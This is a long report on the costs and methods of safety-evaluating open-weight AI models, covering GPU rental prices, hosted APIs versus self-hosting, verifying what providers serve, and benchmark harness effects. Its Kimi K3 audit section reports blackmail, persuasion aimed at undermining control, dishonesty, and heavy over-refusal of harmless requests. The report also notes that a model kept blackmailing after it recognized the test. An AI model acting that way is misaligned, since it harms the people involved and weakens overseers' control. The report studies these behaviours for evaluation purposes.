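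### Prices from 2025 to the end of 2026

GPU rental prices fell for most of 2025. SemiAnalysis's composite H100 price combines advertised prices from many providers with surveys of contract prices. It dropped from $3.60 per GPU-hour in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.79 in July. Many people in the market expected it to keep falling as newer GPUs arrived.

Demand rose sharply instead, partly because more people were using AI agents and open-weight models. SemiAnalysis reported at the time that a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. These figures are the midpoints of the ranges for those months in the firm's own price history. The composite stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March, even though on-demand H100s were sold out from February, so an evaluator who looked only at that price would have seen no sign of the shortage.

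Rental prices rose faster for newer GPUs. Tunguz, an investor, reported that the B200 rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later on Ornn's index. SemiAnalysis put the B200 at $3.68 in April, so the size of the increase depends on the index. Ornn's H100 derivatives product, which is tied to rental prices, reached a record $2.94 on 25 May and then fell 3% to 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*.

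Advertised prices kept rising after that. At one neocloud, Nebius, the on-demand price of an H100 rose from $2.95 in early May to $4.50 on 1 October, and the price of a B300 rose from $6.10 to $9.50 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). A small customer without a contract would have paid about 50% more for the same machine within five months.

The most recent readings vary widely, even for the same GPU.

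- In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported $2.74 for completed H100 rentals at neoclouds and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones.
- Sarı's November medians for advertised on-demand rentals were $3.92 for the H100, $4.61 for the H200, $7.99 for the B200 and $9.32 for the B300.
- On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave "implied" prices of $2.95, $6.88, $9.52 and $10.85 for the same four GPUs.

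Part of the disagreement comes from what each index counts. A provider may advertise a price without having any machines to rent at that price. When Sarı checked listings on 5 November, only 30% of H100 listings and 10% of B300 listings were confirmed as available. Many of the others had an unknown status, so they weren't necessarily sold out.

Transaction prices are what customers paid, but they mostly reflect large buyers. The index behind the $2.74 figure gives more weight to high-volume rentals. Prices in large deals can also follow a different pattern from advertised prices. When neoclouds were listing the B200 and B300 at prices within a few percent of each other, Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* found that privately negotiated deals didn't show the same parity.

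An implied price is usually calculated from another price, such as that of a financial contract. EconoTimes doesn't explain how its implied prices were calculated, and it names no publisher for them or for the October figures, so readers can't check either set. The H200 figure needs the most caution because it had risen 14.7% in a week and was almost 50% above the median advertised price from earlier in the month.

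S&P Global, a financial data company, is trying to create a standard. On 1 December its commodity-pricing unit, Platts, launched daily prices for these four GPUs, with separate figures for on-demand and interruptible rental. *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026) reports that Platts also gives each price per million output tokens, which would make it easier to compare the cost of renting with that of using an API. Cloud companies and traders still have to adopt these prices for them to become a standard.

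There are also signs that the shortage is easing. SpaceX, which rents out GPUs from its own data centers, cut its price for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, from $15.50 to about $11 in late November (Parekh, 2026, *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who have seen AI startups quietly looking for customers to rent their unneeded servers. Any fall in prices may take a while to reach evaluators, because providers rarely change their on-demand prices.

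For someone planning an evaluation, a quote from a provider with machines in stock is more useful than any of these indices. On 5 November, Sarı found H200s advertised from $2.09 to $13.78 per GPU-hour, a gap much larger than the rise in average prices during 2026.

### When renting beats an API

An evaluator can work out how fast a rented server has to run to match an API's price:

```
tokens per second needed =
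   server price per hour ÷ (API price per token × 3,600)
```

If eight H200s rent for $28 an hour, or $3.50 each, and the API charges GLM-5.2's launch price of $4.40 per million output tokens, an hour's rent would buy 6.36 million output tokens from the API. To match that price, the rented server would have to generate about 1,770 tokens per second. If it runs more slowly, the API is cheaper. This ignores input tokens for now.

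Most rents are now higher than that. The table keeps the API price at $4.40, which nearly all of the nine providers Willison found in June were charging.

| Server | Rent per hour | Tokens per second needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 × H200, Jarvislabs, spot | $18.32 | 1,157 |
| 8 × H200, Sarı's November median | $36.88 | 2,328 |
| 8 × H200, Amazon (VPSBenchmarks) | $63.30 | 3,996 |
| 8 × H200, Microsoft (VPSBenchmarks) | $84.80 | 5,354 |
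| 8 × B300, Sarı's November median | $74.56 | 4,707 |

A cheaper API raises the throughput a rented server needs to break even. At Doubleword's batch price of $1.50 per million output tokens, the median H200 server would have to generate about 6,800 tokens per second.

Whether a server can reach these speeds depends mostly on how many requests it handles at once. The GPUs read the active weights from memory to generate each token, and one read can serve many requests. At the median H200 price, QuantTrio's figures for the compressed Kimi K3 imply a cost of about $180 per million output tokens when the server handles one request at a time and about $12 when it handles 64. GLM-5.2 should run faster because it uses about 40 billion parameters per token, compared with Kimi K3's 104 billion. Even so, an evaluator would probably need to keep dozens of requests running constantly to have a chance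 of matching the API.

Input tokens make renting more competitive, because API customers pay for them separately. The 41-task agent test costs $214 at GLM-5.2's API prices with caching, and about three-quarters of that is input. The same money rents the median H200 server for 5.8 hours. To break even, the server has to finish the test in that time, which means writing about 590 tokens per second while also processing the input. Without the cache discount, the API bill is about $914, and the server needs to write only 140 tokens per second. Of all prompting work, long agent tests are therefore where renting is most likely to save money, especially when the API gives no cache discount.

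API providers have lower GPU costs than evaluators and enough customers to keep the GPUs busy, advantages that evaluators can't easily copy. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* estimates the hourly cost of an H200 at $1.22 for hyperscalers and $1.59 for neoclouds, about a third of the median advertised rental price. At $1.59 per GPU-hour, a provider charging $4.40 per million tokens needs to sell only about 800 tokens per second per server to cover the server's cost.

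### Idle hours

The break-even speeds assume that the server is busy for every hour the evaluator pays for. If it is busy for only a tenth of that time, it has to run ten times as fast to break even. For the median H200 server, that is about 23,000 tokens per second, far above any speed QuantTrio or vessl measured.

Evaluation work tends to leave a rented server idle. The evaluator first has to download the weights. An 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2 takes about ten minutes to download at 10 gigabits per second, but at one gigabit per second it takes an hour and forty minutes, which costs about $60 in rent. The software may then take several minutes to set up for the GPUs. The evaluator next does a small trial run and usually has to fix a bug in the harness while the server sits unused.

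The server often isn't fully busy during the test either. An agent stops generating tokens while it waits for a command to finish. Tasks also finish at different times, so a test that began with 41 agents may have only two or three still working on difficult bugs in its last hour. In QuantTrio's measurements, a server handling one request generated tokens at about 7% of the speed it reached with 64.

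The 313 StrongREJECT requests are an extreme case. At 1,000 tokens per second, a server could write all the answers in about ten minutes. Renting it for an eight-hour day to set up the model, run the test and look through the results costs $295, while getting the same answers through an API costs $2.75.

Evaluators can pay for less idle time by shutting the server down while they read transcripts, but then they have to reload the model, and in a shortage another customer may take the machine. If they have reserved the server, they pay for it even while it is off. CAISI has its own cloud servers, and some researchers get GPU time through public allocations, but most small groups have to fit their work around the hours they rent.

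These comparisons don't help an evaluator who has to alter the weights in ways no API offers. Their best option is to prepare everything before renting the large server. They can find most bugs in a harness with a small model on a single GPU, and use a hosted copy of the original model to see how long the answers will be. They can then rent the server for a day or two and run every version of the model they need to test.

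## Testing through a hosted API instead of the weights

A hosted API is usually cheaper than a rented server for tests that only need prompts, but evaluators give up control over how the model runs. The API returns only text and a model name. *Ventor-QTest* treats that name as a claim, because nothing in the response proves which weights produced it.

### What the provider decides

Even a provider that serves the right weights must choose how to run them. It may use a quantized copy, which has lower precision and is cheaper to serve, and customers may not know. Providers also choose the default sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token. An evaluator who doesn't set the temperature gets the provider's default, which may differ from another provider's.

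The provider also turns the evaluator's messages into the exact text that the model reads, using a chat template, a format that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A model learns one format in training and may behave differently with another. The provider can add a hidden system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the evaluator's messages. An instruction there to decline dangerous requests would raise the refusal rate with no change to the weights.

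When an input filter blocks a request, the provider may return a refusal, an error or an empty answer. Ordinary faults can look similar. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes hosted APIs that fail with the wrong error code or an empty error message. A harness that counts every empty answer as a refusal would not distinguish the model's own refusals from filter blocks and faults.

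Li and colleagues, who work at a company that runs an API platform, counted 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3.1 in the company's records from the last quarter of 2025. Services with the same model name differed in speed, error handling and the length of conversation they accepted. A long agent test can therefore fail on one provider because the conversation exceeds that provider's limit, even though the model itself could have continued.

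Gateways may send successive requests to different providers, and a single provider may run several groups of machines with different software. Both the routing and the software can also change during a test.

*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies on the security of hosted models. It describes the API as the customer's only way to see what the provider ran and how much it charged. Only 13.3% of the studies dealt with whether the provider delivers the promised service, keeps it available at a fair cost or can be held accountable. Researchers have focused much more on attacks by users and outsiders.

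### Access that an API withholds

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) explains what evaluators can do with each type of access to a model. The paper is about closed models, but evaluators who use an ordinary API for an open-weight model face most of the same gaps in access.

| Access | What an evaluator can do with it | Safety question it helps answer |
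| --- | --- | --- |
| Full token probabilities | Calculate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear | How often would the model do something very rare? |
| Activations (internal values the model computes as it reads) | Look for patterns linked to lying | Does the model internally represent its own answer as false? |
| Gradients (how much each internal value affects the output) | Search for the changes that most easily break refusals | Would the safeguards hold against an attacker who has the weights? |
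| Fine-tuning | Train away refusals or add dangerous training data | What could the model do for someone who modifies it? |

Token probabilities matter most for rare behavior. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful ones. With the full probabilities, the evaluator can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is, even if the model never produces it during the test. Some APIs return probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, but a very unlikely token won't be among them.

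Prompting is also a poor way to find a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, because the evaluator would have to guess the trigger. Charnock and colleagues write that methods based on inputs and outputs have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. Evaluators who can inspect and alter the model's internal values have more ways to search for one, though they may still miss it.

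The lack of fine-tuning is probably the most serious limitation of testing an open-weight model through a hosted API, because a capable attacker would use a fine-tuned version that the evaluator can't test. Some providers offer fine-tuning, but they decide which training data and methods to allow.

### How much providers differ

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) provided early evidence that a model's name is a poor guide to what an API serves. The method compares many answers from an API with many from the reference weights, and calculates whether both sets could plausibly have come from the same source. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard setup in which the model continues 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages, 50 times each. In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one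 provider) and found that 11 differed from the reference. That result is two years old, and a difference in wording doesn't by itself mean that the answers were worse or less safe.

*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports how the firm Artificial Analysis compared the quality of gpt-oss-120b across providers. The firm ran the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, 32 times per provider with the model's reasoning effort set to high. It updated the results within about a week, after some providers had fixed their services.

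| Provider | Median score in the first results | Median score on 20 August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cerebras, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure's problem was harder to see from outside. Microsoft was running an old version of vLLM, a common program for serving models, that ignored the reasoning setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. An evaluator who tested the model through Azure in early August would have reported worse performance than one who did so two weeks later, even if both had tested it correctly.

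Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, also says in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that the model performs inconsistently across API vendors. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements in which some vendors' tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version.

Moonshot later released a broader set of checks along with Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the strange benchmark scores that users reported came from incorrect sampling settings. The company's API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model is reasoning. Even so, Moonshot found widespread gaps between its API and those of other companies. It competes with these companies for customers, so it has a reason to publicize their failures. However, it has published all but one of its tests, so others can repeat those.

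Moonshot's checks cover sampling settings, image input, long mathematical answers, tool use and coding. Neither these checks nor the gpt-oss-120b results measure refusals or any other safety behavior. There is good evidence that capability varies between providers, but much less about how far safety results vary when the model and all visible settings stay the same.

### Checking an endpoint against a local copy

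Evaluators can't reliably check a provider by running the same prompt on a trusted copy of the model and comparing the answers, because even correctly run copies often give different ones. GPUs round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations, which affects the rounding, depends on the hardware and on how busy the server is. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, which then changes the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through Qwen3-235B, always taking the top token, and produced 80 different answers.

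Their method, Token-DiFR, avoids this problem by having the local copy score the provider's answer instead of writing its own. At temperature zero, it works as follows:

1. The auditor sends prompts to the provider and saves the answers.
2. The auditor feeds each prompt, together with the provider's answer, into a trusted local copy of the model. At every position in the answer, the copy computes a score for each token that could come next.
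3. At each position, the auditor subtracts the score of the provider's token from the highest score. The gap is zero if the provider's token was also the local copy's first choice.
4. The auditor caps the few very large gaps, so that they don't dominate, and averages the rest over many thousands of tokens.
5. The auditor compares this average with averages from local copies that run at known precisions.

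For example, if the local copy scores its top token at 18.2 and the provider's token at 18.1, the two were almost tied, and rounding could explain why the provider's output differs. Rounding is a poor explanation if the provider's token scored 14. An early disagreement doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison, because the local copy always continues from the text the provider returned.

At temperatures above zero, software picks tokens partly at random, so the auditor also needs the provider's random seed and sampling code. With both, more than 98% of tokens matched in the experiments, and about 300 tokens were enough to detect a 4-bit copy almost perfectly. Few public APIs are likely to give auditors everything they need for this. Testing at temperature zero doesn't require this cooperation, but a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for those requests.

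In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used the temperature-zero version on five public services for Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each one 2,000 prompts and scored about 500,000 tokens of output. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit copy, which is what the company advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. The scores didn't identify the cause, so the researchers read the outputs from Cerebras and DeepInfra manually and found that both used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

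An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, but for the largest models this check brings back the hardware cost that the evaluator used an API to avoid. A trusted copy of GLM-5.2 at 16 bits needs a B300 server, which rents for about $75 an hour. Scoring 500,000 tokens would take only about eight minutes at 1,000 tokens per second, and models usually read text faster than they write it. But if downloading, setup and checking take three hours, the rent comes to $224, about 80 times the cost of generating the StrongREJECT answers through the API. By then the evaluator also has a working copy of the model and could run the safety test on it directly.

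The expense of checking providers makes more sense for an organization that checks many of them and publishes the results. A provider's results would go out of date whenever it changed its software, as Azure's did within days.

### Cheaper checks and their limits

Evaluators can look for hidden system prompts without running the model. Most APIs report the number of input tokens because customers pay for them. Wang and colleagues formatted short messages with each model's official chat template, counted the tokens themselves, and compared their counts with the provider's. Counting the tokens requires only the template and the tokenizer, the small program that splits text into tokens, so it can be done on a laptop. If the provider's count is always higher, the provider has probably added text to the prompt.

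A test of 75 open-weight endpoints listed by OpenRouter, a large gateway, found that 44% departed from the official template in some way. A closer examination of nine endpoints found extra tokens on five. The Llama-3.2-3B endpoint had 25 extra tokens, Gemma-3n-E4B had seven and the other three had one each. Twenty-five tokens are enough for a short instruction, but a single token is more likely to be a formatting difference. The evidence for hidden prompts is therefore fairly strong for one or two of the nine endpoints and weak for the rest.

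Even a trivial addition to the prompt can cause false alarms in tests that compare text. In a controlled experiment with five small models, Wang and colleagues added a system message consisting of one space. *Model Equality Testing* then reported a mismatch for three of the five, although the weights were the same. AgentProv, the alternative Wang and colleagues propose, examines which tools a model chooses. It gives the model 20 everyday tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would do each job equally well. Models have stable preferences among such tools, so the auditor can check a model by comparing its choices over 50 attempts per task with those of a trusted copy.

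AgentProv's full check takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar per endpoint. It told apart all 630 pairs of different models in the study. In tests with three kinds of added system message, it raised a false alarm in one of 15 cases, compared with ten for *Model Equality Testing*. On the nine real endpoints, AgentProv passed seven and *Model Equality Testing* passed one. Nobody outside the providers knows what they were running, so it isn't clear how many of those verdicts were right.

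AgentProv's main advantage is a drawback for safety evaluators, because a hidden instruction to refuse dangerous requests may not affect which calendar tool the model picks but does change the behavior they want to measure. AgentProv also failed to flag a 4-bit copy of one of the two models that Wang and colleagues quantized. Its results are good evidence of which model a provider is running, but weaker evidence about how the model is set up, such as whether it has been quantized or given hidden instructions.

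AgentProv and *Model Equality Testing* both need a trusted reference, which for an open-weight model usually means a local copy. They only need samples from that copy, so one group with enough hardware could publish them for everyone else. Gao and colleagues released a million completions from five models along with their method. Token-DiFR can't work this way because the local copy has to score each provider's new text. A dishonest provider could, however, recognize published test questions and answer them with the genuine model.

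Evaluators can also avoid the hardware by using the developer's own API as the reference. *Ventor-QTest* needs a trusted API that returns token probabilities, while the service under test only has to return text. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, also compare endpoints with a trusted one. They ask for random digits and strings, which models produce with characteristic biases. Their method flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, and they attribute this to real differences in quantization and low-level software. If nearly every pair differs, a flag does little to help an evaluator decide whether a provider is good enough for a safety test. The developer's API may also have its own filter or system prompt, in which case its outputs don't reflect the weights alone.

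A simpler check is to compare another provider's results with Moonshot's published scores. Kimi K2.6 scored 98.4% on the 2025 AIME through Moonshot's API, so an evaluator can run the same exam through the other provider and look for a large drop. This check would have caught Azure's reasoning problem, but it wouldn't reveal a filter that only blocks questions about weapons.

A short check can also miss intermittent problems. *Ventor-QTest* measured both average and occasional extreme deviations on seven hosted routes to DeepSeek models. Neither was closely related to GPQA-Diamond scores. But on routes with pronounced extreme deviations, the pass rate on Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark, fell as the agent used the model more. An agent that makes hundreds of calls has more chances to reach a badly configured server. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to approve a provider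 for agent tests on the basis of a few short questions.

Passing a check doesn't guarantee that an API serves the model faithfully. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used *Model Equality Testing* on several "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, and warns that the test covers only the samples the auditor collected. Wang and colleagues cite one case from that study in which an API sold as GPT-5 appeared to be the much smaller GLM-4-9B. Deliberate substitution seems less likely at an established provider. Where researchers found a cause for the differences described above, it was usually old software, a wrong setting or a different template.

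Cryptography could in principle prove which model produced an answer, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving the 626,000 tokens of the StrongREJECT example one after another would take more than 50 years. Zhou and colleagues also found no cryptographic or hardware protection that customers can adopt against a provider without its cooperation.

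### Kimi K3 on two services

Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3, published for Anzen Research in August 2026, is the clearest example of how much a safety result can depend on the service. Agarwal tested Moonshot's own service through OpenRouter, with reasoning turned on and Moonshot's filter active. Agarwal also tested Together.ai's copy of the official 4-bit weights, with reasoning turned off and no filter. The tests used no tools and kept each provider's default sampling settings.

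| Measure | Moonshot: reasoning on, filter on | Together.ai: reasoning off, no filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail in a scenario that invites it | 4% | 22–26% |
| Persuasion attempts, "undermining control" category | 7% | 95% |
| Persuasion attempts, plainly harmful category | 0% | 58% |
| Honesty score on MASK (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Refusal of unsafe requests | 98% | 86.5% |

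The blackmail result from Together.ai is a range because two scoring methods produced different figures. Agarwal ran the scenario 100 times per service, and the 95% confidence interval for Moonshot's 4% runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In two other scenarios, where the model could leak information or cause a death, Kimi K3 did neither.

The choice of service also changes how Kimi K3 compares with other models. In the same blackmail scenario, GPT-4o misbehaved 13% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 98%. Kimi K3 looks safer than GPT-4o on Moonshot's service but less safe on Together.ai's. Their honesty ranking also depends on the service, because GPT-4o's score of 0.54 falls between Kimi K3's two scores.

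The audit can't show that either the filter or reasoning makes Kimi K3 safer, because both changed at the same time. The company, its serving software and possibly the default temperature also changed. An empty answer can't contain blackmail or persuasion, so the filter could have lowered the rates of both without changing the model's behavior. Reasoning could also have lowered them if the model thought through the consequences before answering.

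Recognizing the test doesn't seem to explain the gap. In all 100 transcripts that Agarwal checked by hand, the model had identified the situation as a test. On Together.ai's service, it did so in 91% of the blackmail runs and still blackmailed someone in about a quarter of them.

An additional set of runs on Together.ai's copy with reasoning turned on would have shown how much reasoning changed the result. The remaining gap to Moonshot's result would come from the filter or other differences between the companies. At 100 runs per scenario, this would have added little to the cost.

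The cause is clear in only one row of the table, where Moonshot's service returned empty answers to most of the harmless requests. The 70% refusal rate in that row mainly measures the service's filter, since the weights themselves refused only 4%. A filter also distorted a capability test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by blocking 757 of the 1,273 questions in WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice set about hazardous biology. The model scored 26.4% overall, about what guessing would achieve, but 65.1% on the questions that weren't blocked.

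Agarwal's audit tested an open-weight model but still depended on a closed service, OpenAI's API, for GPT-4o and one of the judge models. After Agarwal sent biology questions and related answers through the API on 6 and 8 August, OpenAI revoked the key for prohibited biological use. Agarwal searched the logs and found no answers that the revocation had blocked or cut short, so it probably didn't affect the results, but it could easily have stopped a longer audit halfway. A self-hosted judge would avoid this risk, but it needs its own GPU.

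These numbers come from one auditor, who published them independently, and they need confirmation. Agarwal invited Moonshot to respond four days before the audit came out, but it had not replied by then. The limitations section is empty. An appendix puts the spread between the two services at 22% to 26%, which conflicts with the 4% in the main results. Agarwal describes all the logs as public but also says that Kimi K3's answers to individual knowledge questions are missing. Agarwal's advice to report a range of results, with the configuration behind each one, is sound even if some of the figures turn out to be wrong.

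### When an API is good enough

The choice of service matters more for some results than for others. SaferAI, a nonprofit, evaluated GLM-5.2 on offensive cybersecurity and on biology that could be misused. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of the tasks and was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in capability. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cybersecurity benchmark.

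SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused nothing would mean much the same whether it used a hosted API or ran its own copy of the model. A filter can only add refusals, so if the model answers a request through a hosted service, the weights evidently allow it. A hidden system prompt could make a model more willing to help with attacks, but a provider would have little reason to write one. A high refusal rate is harder to interpret, because it could come from the model, a filter or both.

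The capability scores depend more on the setup. Most of the faults researchers have found at providers make a model look weaker, so a score from an API is best read as a minimum. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests on a self-hosted copy, which removes the uncertainty about provider faults, and CAISI also self-hosted the model. Self-hosting is worth the expense when evaluators want to measure how dangerous a model could be at its most capable.

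An API works well for the many evaluations with more modest aims. Evaluators can start as soon as a provider lists the model, without applying for a GPU quota or waiting for a server. They also test the model in the form that many people use. *Ventor-QTest* notes that the smallest official setup for Kimi K2 with long conversations takes 16 GPUs, so most of its users have to go through a provider. For an evaluator who wants to know what Moonshot's customers see, the filter is part of the product and the 4% blackmail rate is the relevant one, but it would be a mistake to report that rate as a property of the weights.

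Evaluators can also test the model through several providers. If it behaves the same way on services with different software and filters, the weights are the most likely reason. Evaluators should choose each provider themselves instead of letting a gateway choose, set the temperature and reasoning effort explicitly, and count empty answers separately from refusals. At GLM-5.2's launch price, generating the StrongREJECT answers through five providers would cost about $14, less than a fifth of the price of one hour on a B300 server.

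## Canonical tools and convenient substitutes

Two careful groups can test the same weights and report quite different scores, because a test has many settings besides the model. Evaluators who keep to a reference setup, the canonical way to run a test, can compare their results with other people's. Each part of the setup has a cheaper or easier substitute.

| Part | Reference | Usual substitute | Error it can introduce |
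| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and precision | The developer's files, at a stated precision | A smaller quantized copy, or whatever a hosted API serves | Weaker answers or different refusals |
| Inference engine (the program that runs the model) | The engine and version the developer recommends | The one already installed | Ignored settings, answers cut short |
| Chat template and sampling settings | The developer's template, temperature and reasoning effort | The harness's defaults | Less reasoning, answers in a format the scorer can't read |
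| Harness | The benchmark's own code, with tools the model knows | A general-purpose harness | Failed tool calls that look like lack of ability |
| Task set | Every item in a stated version | A subset, or only the items that run without trouble | Missed rare failures, an easier or harder test |
| Scorer | The benchmark's designated scorer, prompt and cutoff | A cheaper judge model or a keyword search | A different definition of success |

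Some of these errors are small. Epoch AI compared how four popular code libraries run GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, and found four different prompts and default temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0. When it varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as scores vary across repeated runs of a single setup. Changing how a model is split across GPUs also has a small but measurable effect.

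Agent tests are more sensitive to how a model is accessed. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model scored 23 percentage points higher on tau-bench, a customer-service test, through MiniMax's own API format than through the standard one.

### CAISI's setup for GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is a good example of a careful setup. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers with H200, B200 and B300 GPUs. It avoided hosted APIs, including Z.ai's own, and warned that their results could differ, especially for security and safeguards. It used Z.ai's recommended settings for temperature, system prompt, context length and reasoning.

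The choice of precision was less obvious because Z.ai publishes both 16-bit and 8-bit weights, as its *GLM 5* download page shows. CAISI chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users, judging by a listing on OpenRouter. It was also more convenient because it needs half the memory.

CAISI also used the two published scores it reproduced, on GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME, to check that quantization hadn't significantly reduced performance. The scores are weak evidence about safety, because neither test measures whether the 8-bit copy refuses the same requests as the 16-bit one.

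For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a one-line prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. The five models in CAISI's results scored within four points of one another on each of the three mathematics tests, so leaving out the prompt could have moved GLM-5.2 from the middle of the group to last place.

CAISI also needed two setups for the closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It measured their capabilities with the companies' filters off, to see the most the models could do, and tested their safeguards with the filters on, as the public gets them. GLM-5.2 had no added filter in either case, because a person who self-hosts it wouldn't have one. CAISI didn't test a copy of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed, so it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

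### When the canonical version is unclear

CAISI ran its own version of ExploitBench, the test of exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine, rather than the original program. It rewrote the benchmark in Inspect, the UK AISI's open-source evaluation framework, and tuned the agent to match the public version closely. It also turned on "AutoNudge", apparently the original's coaching feature, which sends an agent reminders to submit its work, warnings when turns are running out and prompts to continue if it stops early.

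Lee and Brumley, who created ExploitBench, use the version without coaching as their primary measurement because coaching partly tests how well a model follows instructions. With coaching, GPT-5.5 built an engine-level exploit component (the stage after a crash) for 22 of the 41 bugs instead of 13, and Kimi K2.6 did so for three instead of none. GLM-5.1 stayed at three. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, though its runs also had about three times as many API failures.

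The two groups also report different measures. CAISI gives the share of all possible milestones a model reached, which was 21.4% for GLM-5.2, while Lee and Brumley count the bugs on which a model reached each stage in the best of three attempts. CAISI's figures are useful for comparing the models it tested itself, but they can't be compared directly with the original results.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, has a similar difficulty. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 75.3% and noted that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in the system prompt, harness and token budget. Its budget was 500,000 weighted tokens per problem:

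```
weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input
```

An agent that rereads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000 on each turn, as in the earlier cost example, uses at least 2,000 weighted tokens per turn, so it has to stop before turn 250. An evaluator with a larger budget might see it solve a few more problems.

These differences can change a ranking. In late 2025, CAISI scored Kimi K2 Thinking at 56.2% and Claude Opus 4 at 66.7% on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone can move Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15 points. Anyone who takes one model's score from CAISI and the other's from somewhere else could therefore rank them in the wrong order.

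Developers also use more than one setup. Z.ai's model card, *GLM 5.2 FP8*, describes one harness with a specially written prompt for SWE-Bench Pro, another harness for DeepSWE, and GPT-5.5 as a judge model. Z.ai also reports Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores under two harnesses, according to Hugging Face's *Add Terminal-Bench 2.1 evaluation results*. To reproduce all these scores, an outsider would need several programs and paid access to a closed model.

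### How much the harness matters

One of the widest gaps is for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scored 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified in OpenAI's published results but only 26% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The leaderboard's logs contain 860 calls to apply_patch, a file-editing tool that the model had learned to use in training but that the leaderboard's harness didn't provide.

*In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) tested this explanation on the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Mavrin gave the model tasks without defining any tools, recorded which tools it tried to call, and built a harness that supplied them and used the model's own message format instead of converting it to the standard one. The model then scored 60.4% at high reasoning effort, compared with OpenAI's published 60.7%, and 53.3% at medium effort, compared with 53.2%.

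At high effort, Mavrin retried the runs that exceeded the model's context limit, which may have raised that score slightly. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its harness, so outsiders can't tell whether it did the same. The medium-effort result doesn't have this problem and is just as close. Mavrin ran the model without splitting it across GPUs, so the work mainly required one person's time rather than hardware.

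*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects other large gaps. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standardized harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), however, found that no harness was better on average across seven models, and that changing the harness usually altered about as many outcomes as rerunning the same one. The exceptions were particular pairs of model and harness, some of which scored higher and some lower.

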